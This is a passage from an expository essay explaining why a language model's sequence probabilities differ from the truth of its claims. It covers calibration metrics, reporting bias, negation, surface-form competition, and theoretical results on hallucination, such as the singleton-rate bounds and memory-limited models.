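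*OpenHalDet* starts with coarse labels. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the benchmark drops the abstentions. *OpenHalDet* labels whole responses on the grounds that smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries and computer code. That is sensible for comparing detectors, but a response with nine correct statements and one error has to be labelled either correct or a hallucination.

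### Calibration with graded labels

We check calibration by counting the true claims among those with similar scores, which assumes that each claim is either true or not. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-judge, a version of GPT-3, to label answers as true or false. They could plot its calibration because its score is the probability it assigns to the word "yes". The mirror's score of 0.9 is not a probability that a claim is true.

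Suppose we have ten sentences, each true to degree 0.7, and a system gives each a score of 0.7. If we count every sentence with a degree of at least 0.5 as true, all ten are true and the calibration error is 0.3. If we count only wholly true sentences, none are true and the error is 0.7. If we compare the average score with the average degree of truth, the error is 0. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the differences in error come entirely from how we treat the labels.

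The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between scores $p_i$ and labels $y_i$, with 0 as the best result:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Normally, each label is 1 (true) or 0 (false). If a claim has probability *q* of being true, the expected penalty for a score of *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The measure therefore rewards honest probabilities. The same algebra works when the label *y* can be any number from 0 to 1:

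$$E[(p-y)^2] = (p - E[y])^2 + \text{Var}(y)$$

The best score is now the expected label. If the labels are degrees of truth, the expected label is Smith's expected truth value. Williams notes that James Joyce's accuracy-based argument for probabilities can also be adapted to degrees of truth.

The last term in the formula, the variance, is a penalty that doesn't depend on *p*. For the man behind the screen, 0.7 is the best score in all three cases. The remaining penalty is 0 if he is certainly man 30, 0.09 if he is equally likely to be man 0 or man 60, and 0.21 if he is man 0 with probability 0.7 and man 100 otherwise. A dataset full of known borderline cases can therefore produce better Brier scores than one full of sharp but uncertain claims, even if the system chooses *p* equally well on both.

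If raters supply the labels, the system learns to predict their judgments. When seven out of ten raters accept the false sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a score of 0.7 matches the average label.

AUROC is easier to adapt because it uses only the order of the labels. We can take pairs of statements with different labels and count how often the score ranks them correctly, much as Roitero and colleagues did when they compared the crowd with experts. Averages and squared errors also depend on the distances between labels, and Roitero and colleagues caution that we can't assume PolitiFact's steps are equally spaced. If we number the steps evenly from 0 to 5 and divide by 5, "half true" becomes 0.6, whereas TruthfulQA gives 0.1 to an answer that mixes truth and falsehood. A system that gives such a statement 0.6 has a squared error of 0 on the first scale and 0.25 on the second.

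## Why the probability of a sentence differs from its truth

Sequence likelihood is a language model's estimate of how likely a whole text is to appear in exactly those words. It is also a number between 0 and 1, but it isn't a degree of truth, a probability of being true or a measure of closeness to the truth. A common mistake can therefore have a fairly high likelihood, and a true sentence about an obscure subject can have a tiny one.

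### Being written and being true

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use separate symbols for the two probabilities. For a text *z*, *p*(*z*) is how often people write *z*, and *p*(⟦*z*⟧) is the probability that *z* is true. A language model that had learned the frequencies of its training text perfectly would give us *p*(*z*). These frequencies come from writers with different beliefs:

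$$p(z) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, p(z \mid w)$$

Here *w* is a complete set of beliefs, *p*(*w*) is the chance that a writer holds it, and *p*(*z* | *w*) is the chance that a writer with those beliefs produces *z*.

In the theory's simplest case, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose writers are evenly divided over whether John has zero, one, two or three cats, and each writes one of only four available sentences.

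| Sentence | Probability of being true | Probability of being written |
|---|---|---|
| John has no cats | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| John has at least one cat | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| John has at least two cats | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| John has at least three cats | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The probability that a sentence is written can differ from the probability that it is true, even when writers write only what they believe. In this example, "John has no cats" is half as likely to be true as "John has at least two cats", but writers produce it more often because someone who thinks John has no cats has only one sentence to choose from, while someone who thinks he has three cats can choose among three.

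The middle column gives the probability of truth across writers' beliefs, which may be mistaken. Merrill and colleagues call writers truthful if they believe what they write, and point out that such writers can still produce falsehoods. So even a perfect method for recovering *p*(⟦*z*⟧) from likelihoods would measure how widely people believe a claim, not whether it is true.

More realistic writers, whom Merrill and colleagues call Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice, try to be informative without going on too long:

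$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)\bigr)$$

*I* measures how much a listener learns from *z* about what the writer believes, *c* is the effort of producing *z* (measured by its length, for example), and *α* is the weight the writer puts on being informative. Each extra unit of effort divides the probability of *z* by about 2.7. Long sentences and sentences that add nothing to what the listener knows are therefore less likely to appear, however true they are.

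The probability that a sentence is written and the probability that it is true also follow different rules. The probabilities of all possible complete texts add up to 1, so one text can become more likely only if others become less likely. Truth has no such limit, since "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is in Australia" can both be certain. A claim can never be more likely to be true than something it entails, but it can be more likely to be written. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" entails "Canberra is the capital of Australia or of Peru", which hardly anyone would write.

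When a model answers a question, its probability for an answer can also differ from the chance that the answer is right. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) discusses a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues text will say "heads" as often as people write it in such contexts, which may be more than 60%. A model that tries to guess correctly should say "heads" every time, which would make it right 60% of the time. If it said "heads" only 60% of the time, it would be right 52% of the time. The model that always says "heads" gives it a probability of 1, though the coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6.

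Base models resemble the first of these, because they have only learned to predict text. Post-training turns them into assistants by rewarding good answers, which moves them towards the second. Wagner and Abend therefore think it is a mistake to expect an assistant's token probabilities to match its chances of being right. Their argument is about what models are trained to do, so the probabilities could still be informative in practice. Copying people's answers faithfully would not solve the problem either. In an example based on a survey of American adults, a model that copied their answers would say one time in ten that the Earth is flat.

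### Message and grammar

Linguists met a similar problem long before modern language models. In 1957, Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody had any reason to say but which is grammatical. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain how a string's probability can depend on grammar without revealing it. In their account, a writer has a message *m* and expresses it either grammatically (*g* = 1) or with an error (*g* = 0):

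$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

*P*(*m*) is the probability that someone wants to convey the message, *P*(*g* | *m*) is the probability that they express it with an error or without one, depending on the value of *g*, and *P*(*s* | *m*, *g*) is the probability that the result is this exact string. For simplicity, this breakdown assumes that each message has only one grammatical form, so a choice between two good wordings counts as part of the message.

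One illustration combines "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings. Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. Because the Earth has one moon, people seldom mention several. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because the rarity of the message lowered the probability more than the grammatical error did.

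We can work out when this happens. The probability of a grammatical string is roughly that of its message. For a string with one error, we multiply the message's probability by *ε*/*K*, where *ε* is the small chance of making an error and *K* is the number of different errors the writer could have made. A grammatical string with message $m_g$ therefore beats an ungrammatical one with message $m_u$ when

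$$\log P(m_g) - \log P(m_u) > \log \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

The right-hand side is negative. If the two strings share a message, the left-hand side is 0, so the grammatical string is more probable. If they don't, the difference between the messages can be far larger than the penalty for the error.

Suppose a grammatical error makes a string 1,000 times less likely, which adds about 10 bits of surprisal. If the surprisals of messages follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 bits, a random grammatical string is more probable than a random ungrammatical one 92% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 bits, this falls to 64%, even though the error still adds the same 10 bits.

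Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences:

- The two sentences in a matched pair should have similar log probabilities, because they share a message. The correlation was strong, and it was generally weaker for pairs that differed more in meaning.
- The difference in log probability within a pair should follow the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages. The correlation again weakened for less closely matched pairs in English, but not clearly in Chinese.
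- Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much better in matched pairs than in a mixed pool.

The last prediction matters most here. It explains the study's earlier figures of about 80% for matched pairs and at most 0.75 for the pool. The gap looks small because 0.75 was the best of five scores, some of which corrected for length or word frequency.

A model's internal activations can encode a distinction that its string probabilities don't clearly show. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise grammatical sentences from the activations of 25 models. In one test, they trained the classifiers on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If the classifiers had tracked only probability, they should have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by no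 more than 3.2 percentage points for any model.

### Applying the argument to truth

The theory concerns grammar, and extending it to truth is an analogy. We can split a sentence's probability into three factors:

$$P(s) = P(\text{topic}) \times P(\text{claim} \mid \text{topic}) \times P(\text{wording} \mid \text{claim})$$

The probability of a sentence depends on how often people write about its topic, how likely they are to make this claim about it, and how likely they are to put the claim in these words, at this length. Truth can affect only the second of these, which also depends on whether the claim is interesting, surprising or too obvious to mention.

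The numbers below are invented to show how the factors can combine. They are surprisals in bits, so we add them, and a higher total means a less likely sentence.

| Sentence | Topic | Claim | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | 20 | 1 | 6 | 27 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | 20 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau (true) | 30 | 1 | 6 | 37 |

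Comparing the two Australian sentences gives the right answer, because the topic and wording cancel, leaving a 3-bit difference in the claim. But no cut-off on the total accepts both true sentences and rejects the false one, because people write much less about Palau. If the sentences were answers to questions, the likelihood would be conditional on the question, so most of the difference in topic would disappear, but differences in wording would remain.

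*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studies models' internal activations using pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differ by one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The same design works for likelihoods. FACTOR, a test from *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023), compares a model's likelihood for a factual statement with its likelihoods for false variations. FACTOR scores ranked models differently from perplexity and agreed better with how factual the models' own writing was.

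Likelihood still carries some information about truth when the statements are unmatched. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored nearly 49,000 true and false statements on six topics. Perplexity separated true from false better than chance but far from reliably, with an AUROC of 0.72 in English and an average of 0.64 over eight languages.

The analogy between grammaticality and truth breaks down partly because an ungrammatical sentence can convey the same message as its grammatical partner, but a false sentence can't make the same claim as a true one. Replacing "star" with "planet" changes what the sentence says as well as whether it is true. Even in a carefully matched pair, the difference in likelihood may reflect how often people make each claim or how common the two words are.

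False claims also vary in frequency much more than grammatical errors do. Grammatical errors are mostly slips, and the theory assumes that they are about equally rare whatever the message. Some false claims are typing errors that occur once, while others are misconceptions, advertisements or lines from novels that people repeat for decades. If people state a falsehood more often than the corresponding truth, being false raises the sentence's probability instead of lowering it, and even a perfectly matched comparison gives the wrong answer.

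### Competition between wordings

The same claim can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives a multiple-choice question about what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible choice, but most people would say "bathtub".

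Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.4, "a bathtub" 0.2, "puddle" 0.05 and "whirlpool bath" 0.02, but the only listed options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". "Puddle" scores higher, even though the model put at least 62% of its probability on wordings of the right answer. Holtzman and colleagues describe a similar case with GPT-3. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, the model gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" scored higher when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A."

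Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much harm this competition between wordings of the same answer can do. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.1 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to other words for a puddle, their combined probability with "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. In general, competition can't change the choice when the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

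Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt, along with a couple of solved examples, removed most of the competition between wordings. For models trained to follow instructions, the remaining competition could have affected at most 5% of answers on each of three datasets. Yet accuracy didn't always improve, and for some base models it dropped substantially, so competition between wordings is only one reason the most probable answer can be wrong. But someone scoring free text has no list of options to put in the prompt, so a true answer in unusual words will still get a low probability.

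### What people leave unsaid

People rarely state the obvious. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the resulting mismatch between text and the world. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention the colour of an object less often when it has one typical colour than when it has several. Bananas are usually yellow, so calling one yellow adds little information. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that language models tend to call bananas green.

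Text also under-reports likely events and over-reports unlikely ones, while impossible events hardly appear at all, according to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022). The probability a model gives a sentence should therefore be better at separating possible events from impossible ones than common events from rare ones. However, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

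It is also hard to predict what people will leave out. Gricean writers avoid repeating themselves, so they would hardly ever add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats". *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) tested this on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Likelihoods helped identify sentences that followed logically from earlier ones, but on the broad collections of examples the effect ran opposite to the Gricean prediction. Sentences that followed were more likely, relative to those that didn't, than the theory predicted.

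The theory seems to have been wrong about how people write. When the researchers checked books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. They estimated that Gricean writers would produce such a sentence at most once in about 20,000 sentences. Real people repeat themselves, for example when they explain something. The likelihoods contained information about meaning, but nobody could have known which way to interpret it without first studying real text.

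### "The city of Paris is not in France"

Negation provides the clearest case in which likelier statements tend to be false. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected simple true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'nose'", along with false ones of the same form. They then made a second version of each set by inserting "not", which makes every true statement false and every false one true. The table shows how the log probability from LLaMA-2-70B correlated with truth.

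| Statements | Plain | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words and meanings | 0.95 | −0.89 |

Likelihood predicted truth very well for the plain statements, but among the negated ones, the more likely statements were usually false.

After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the sentence false. The probabilities below are invented, but they follow this pattern.

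| Sentence | Truth value | Probability of the last word |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | true | 0.9 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | false | 0.001 |
| The city of Paris is not in France | false | 0.2 |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | true | 0.01 |

"France" is the more probable word both times, because text about Paris so often mentions France. Adding "not" weakens this association without reversing it. People also have little reason to write that Paris is not in Japan, since a denial is usually worth making only when someone might believe the opposite.

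The two negated sentences have the same topic, form and number of words, so matching alone doesn't make likelihood a guide to truth. Matching removes the effects of topic and length, leaving how likely people are to say one thing rather than the other. For plain statements about cities, this usually agrees with the facts. Negated statements show the opposite pattern, so in a pool of both kinds the overall correlation could fall almost anywhere between the two.

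LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, and the exact figures may not hold for current models. But ignorance of geography doesn't explain the failure, because the same model gave high likelihoods to true affirmative statements about the same cities. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on its internal activations that could tell true statements from false ones. A model that predicted human text more accurately would still give a low probability to true denials that people have no reason to write.

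### Why likelihood follows truth at all

Despite these other influences, the correlations for plain statements are high for two reasons. People mostly write what they believe, and on simple matters such as where Paris is, most of them are right. A true claim also recurs in the same form across many sources, whereas mistakes tend to differ from each other.

Suppose 100 web pages give a politician's year of birth, and 60 of them are right. If the other 40 are spread evenly over 20 wrong years, each wrong year appears twice. A model that copied these frequencies would give the right year a probability of 0.6 and each wrong year 0.02, so the right year would be 30 times as likely as any one wrong year. If the 40 pages had all copied the same mistake, the right year would still have a probability of 0.6, but the wrong year would have 0.4. If 60 pages shared a mistake and 40 gave the right year,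 the model would give the wrong year the higher probability.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours correct text beyond the effects of frequency. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution a higher average log probability than the incorrect one in 87.4% of pairs.

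That figure exaggerates the preference for truth, because random errors can take many forms and a model may spread its probability over all of them. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every wrong solution his error generator could produce. Copying the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%, and smaller models gave it less than 50%. Any test that compares a true statement with just one false variation can exaggerate in the same way, since the model may have spread much more probability over other false statements.

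The results changed in another set of problems, where every incorrect solution of a given type followed the same false rule. The correct solutions received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. Training did not favor the truth over an equally common false rule. But when a different false rule corrupted only one step of the working, the correct solution received 55.6%, so a consistent error can still be less probable than the truth. These were tiny models trained on artificial data, but popular misconceptions are consistent in much the same way; for example, most people who get the capital of Australia wrong say Sydney.

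## What has been proved about probability as a test of validity

Krestnikov's small models learned from text in which half the solutions were wrong, but a model trained only on true statements can also produce false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a base model that matches the statistics of its training text should still make errors about facts that it can't work out from that text. Their proof uses the model's probability for a string as a test of whether the string is valid.

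### A base model as a classifier

The theorem concerns a finite set of plausible strings, for example every statement that gives some person a birthday. Each string belongs either to the set of valid strings *V*, of size |*V*|, or to the set of errors *E*, of size |*E*|. The training text follows a distribution *p*, which gives no probability to errors, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat{p}$. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat{p}$ gives to strings in *E*, which is how often the model produces an error when it generates text freely.

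Kalai and colleagues then define a second task, called Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives one string at a time and has to label it as valid or as an error. Half of the strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. The model becomes a classifier through a simple rule: label a string valid if $\hat{p}$ gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and label it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, err<sub>iiv</sub>, is the share of strings that this rule labels wrongly. The theorem is

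$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term is $\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$, where *A* is the set of strings above the threshold. It is 0 if the model produces these strings exactly as often as they occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues treat $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, but it compares the model's output with how often people write something, whereas calibration in the earlier sense compares a score with how often claims are true.

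The proof looks at each side of the threshold separately:

- Above the threshold, the only mistakes are errors that the rule accepts. Each of these makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
- Below the threshold, the only mistakes are valid strings that the rule rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If δ is 0, the model also puts 30% of its own probability below the threshold. Very little of this can go to valid strings, because there are only |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|. The rest goes to errors.

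The argument needs a sharp division between valid strings and errors. Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be natural for long texts. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the theorem and acknowledges that vague claims make hallucination hard to define and measure. It avoids this difficulty by leaving the set of errors abstract, so someone applying the theorem to "man 50 is tall" would first have to decide whether the sentence is valid or an error.

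### Guessing birthdays

Take a person whose birthday never appears in the training text, and ignore leap years. One of the 365 possible claims is valid and 364 are errors. With nothing to go on, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the rule labels every claim an error. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one. But the true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No claim is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and the theorem gives

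$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 0.99725$$

The guesser's true error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726, so the bound is almost exact.

Suppose 100 people appear equally often in the training distribution, and the model has seen the birthdays of 80 of them. The table compares four models, the last of which has learned all 100 birthdays.

| Model | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
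|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the 80 known birthdays and guesses the other 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| States only the 80 known birthdays | 0.1 | 0.2 | below 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 | 0 |
| States all 100 birthdays correctly | 0 | 0 | below 0 | 0 |

The second and third models avoid errors by being miscalibrated. The second puts all its probability on 80 claims that make up only 80% of the training distribution, and the third produces a sentence that isn't in the training distribution in this example. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) make similar checks in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes from a lecture by Kalai. They consider a perfect model, a model that always answers "I don't know" and one that repeats valid text.

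Horokh and Rizzo also explain why we should expect δ to be small in a base model. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprisal of the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every string above the threshold by 1 + *α* and rescale so that the total is 1 again. When *α* is close to 0, the loss changes with *α* at a rate of $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$. If this rate isn't 0, a small adjustment in one direction would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that adjustment has not yet minimised its loss.

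This argument applies only to models trained to predict text. Post-training has other goals and can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

### Facts that appear only once

To apply the theorem to real text, we need to know how many facts are missing from a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already connected this number to a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a sample contains ten statements of birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about three people known only from their obituaries. Three of the ten statements report a fact that appears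 only once, so the singleton rate is 0.3. The Good–Turing method uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will report a fact not yet in the sample. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the method works well on large samples.

A calibrated model has to reserve probability about equal to the singleton rate for claims absent from its training text. It can't separate the true unseen claims from the false ones, which greatly outnumber them, so most of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. The hallucination rate should therefore be at least about the singleton rate minus miscalibration. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is free of errors, that each document contains at most one factual claim, and, in the simplest version, that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true. These assumptions suit claims about what someone had for lunch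 or details in an obituary, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new cases.

Kalai and Vempala define calibration over pieces of information rather than tokens, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. They point out that older models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish. However, their definition may make calibration impractical to measure outside artificial settings where each fact has one standard wording.

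The 2025 paper derives a similar result from the Is-It-Valid theorem and extends it to questions and to answers of "I don't know". The main step is to show that the classifier can't beat chance on a fact missing from the training text. Suppose its rule accepts 100 of the 365 dates for someone's birthday. The true date is equally likely to be any of the 365, so the rule rejects it with probability 265/365, and on average it accepts 100/365 of the false dates. These two error rates add up to 1 however many dates the rule accepts. The test weights them equally, so the expected misclassification rate is 1/2. The same holds for any rule that relies only on the training text.

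With a probability of at least 99%, the resulting bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the number of wrong answers to question *c* (364 for a birthday), and *N* is the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is only approximately right, because with δ = 0 the formula gives an error rate of at least about 7.7% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million. No general lower bound can be much higher than the singleton rate, though, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most slightly above it. This learner memorises every answer it sees and guesses evenly on the rest.

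*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Miao and Kearns trained simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 statements about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound, because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a small part of the training data, as little as 5% of it. Hallucination fell by up to 40%, with no loss of accuracy. The result supports the theory's prediction of a trade-off between calibration and avoiding hallucination, though the models and facts were much simpler than those in ordinary use.

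The singleton bound doesn't cover every hallucination. National capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is close to 0, and the bound can't explain why a model would name Sydney as Australia's capital. Published books and articles also tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent this information poorly and so store titles less reliably than a database would.

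### Random errors and likely errors

The theorem proves that if the classifier does badly, the model must produce errors. It doesn't prove that probability can't tell true outputs from false ones. Rearranging the formula even gives some support for probability as a test. Since err<sub>iiv</sub> can be no more than half the sum of err, |*V*|/|*E*| and δ, a well-calibrated base model that rarely errs must have a low misclassification rate.

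However, a classifier can be almost perfect on the Is-It-Valid test and useless for checking a model's outputs, because the test's false strings are uniformly random errors and a model's own errors are not. Suppose 1,000 cities are plausible answers when someone asks for the capital of Australia, and a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. The threshold is 1/999, so the rule accepts both. Sydney is only one of 999 equally likely errors in the test, so accepting it produces a misclassification rate of about 0.05%. But the model answers "Sydney" 40% of the time, and the rule accepts that answer every time. The theorem still holds, because its lower bound in this case is exactly 0.

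But a model can hallucinate about as often as the theorem requires and still give probabilities that reveal nearly every hallucination. If we ask the first model in the table for the birthdays of all 100 people, it gives its answer a probability of 1 for the 80 it has learned and 1/365 for the 20 it has to guess. Any cut-off between these values accepts all the learned answers and rejects all the guesses. The guesses are detectable because the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates, as a model with no information should. A real model may instead give one wrong date a higher probability than the others, and post-trained models can be very confident in false answers.

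How often a model must produce falsehoods is a separate question from whether those falsehoods have lower probabilities than its true outputs. Kalai and colleagues answer the first question for certain kinds of facts. On the second, they show only that probability can't distinguish the true answer from other candidates when the model has never seen the fact.

### Too little memory

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, give a reason why some false claims should score as highly as true ones. In their setting, a model is trained on every fact, any other claim counts as false, and the model only has to remember which claims were in its training data. But its memory is limited, and the facts follow no pattern that would let it compress them.

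For each claim, the model outputs an estimate of the probability that the claim is a fact. Training penalises it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake is very expensive. We might therefore expect a model that is short of memory to forget some facts, or to give uncertain claims a middling score. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is different when facts are very rare among plausible claims. The model should give every fact the same high score, give most false claims 0, and give the remaining false claims exactly the score of a fact. The share of false claims in this last group is

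$$q = 2^{-b}$$

where *b* is the number of bits of memory the model spends on each fact. With 10 bits per fact, *q* is about 1 in 1,000. If there are a million false claims for every fact, nearly 1,000 of them per fact get the same score as the facts do. Each extra bit halves this number. No threshold can help, since one that accepts any fact also accepts all of these false claims.

This strategy resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970 that programmers use to check whether an item is on a list. The filter saves space by storing a row of bits, all 0 at first, instead of the items. For each item on the list, it computes several positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, it computes that item's positions and accepts the item if they all hold a 1. It never rejects an item on the list, but it sometimes accepts one that isn't, because the listed items have together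 set all of that item's bits to 1.

The scores in this result come from training on labelled claims, so they are not sequence likelihoods. A second result applies to any rule that accepts or rejects claims, including a threshold on likelihood. With a fixed amount of memory, such a rule can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones.

To test the theory, Guo and Li trained small models to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Most other strings scored near 0, but some scored in the same high range as the ones the models were trained to recognise. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identity numbers or real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books). The scores needed 14% to 22% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates, which is close to the best possible trade-off.

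The result applies only to arbitrary details, such as phone numbers, and only when a model has too little memory for them. Guo and Li argue that this can happen even in models with billions of parameters, because grammar, reasoning and other regular knowledge take priority over isolated facts. Looking facts up in an external database avoids the limit. For a model without one, the theory predicts hallucinations that a confidence threshold would miss. A threshold could catch guesses about birthdays, because the model spreads its probability evenly over the possible dates.

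### Copying a long string

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler kind of correctness than the truth of claims. A model receives a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol and has to copy the string exactly. The paper proves that if a model can confidently copy one endless pattern, cut off at any length, it copies some other strings wrongly at almost the same perplexity.

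The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The model is a transformer that reads text from left to right, like most current language models, and it represents word positions in one of the usual ways.
- It always outputs the more probable symbol.
- There is an infinite string, such as 000…, whose first *n* symbols the model copies correctly for every *n*. It gives each correct symbol a probability that stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin.
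- No symbol's probability falls below some tiny positive minimum, so that no logarithm is infinite.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues that changing a small enough share of a long input barely changes such a model's output probabilities. Flipping one symbol in a very long string that the model copies correctly changes only a tiny share of the input, so every output probability stays nearly the same. Since the original symbols were more probable than any alternative by a fixed margin, they remain the most probable. The model therefore outputs the original string, which is no longer the right answer.

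Veličković and colleagues compute perplexity from the probabilities the model gives to the symbols in the correct copy. For the altered string, all but one of these are about as high as before. The flipped symbol has a high surprisal, but its effect on the average over a long string is negligible. Suppose the string has 1,000 symbols, and the model gives 0.99 to each symbol it outputs and 0.01 to the flipped symbol. With natural logarithms, the average surprisal (the log-perplexity) is 0.0101 for the string the model copies correctly and 0.0146 for the one it gets wrong. With 10,000 symbols, the second figure falls to 0.0105. The model's wrong output also has a low perplexity, because the model gave every symbol in it a high probability.

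This example assumes that the model always takes the more probable symbol. If it instead picked symbols at random according to its probabilities, it would copy even the original 1,000 symbols correctly only about once in 23,000 attempts. Veličković and colleagues extend the argument to random sampling, but this requires the chance of an error on each symbol to be far smaller than 1 divided by the length of the string.

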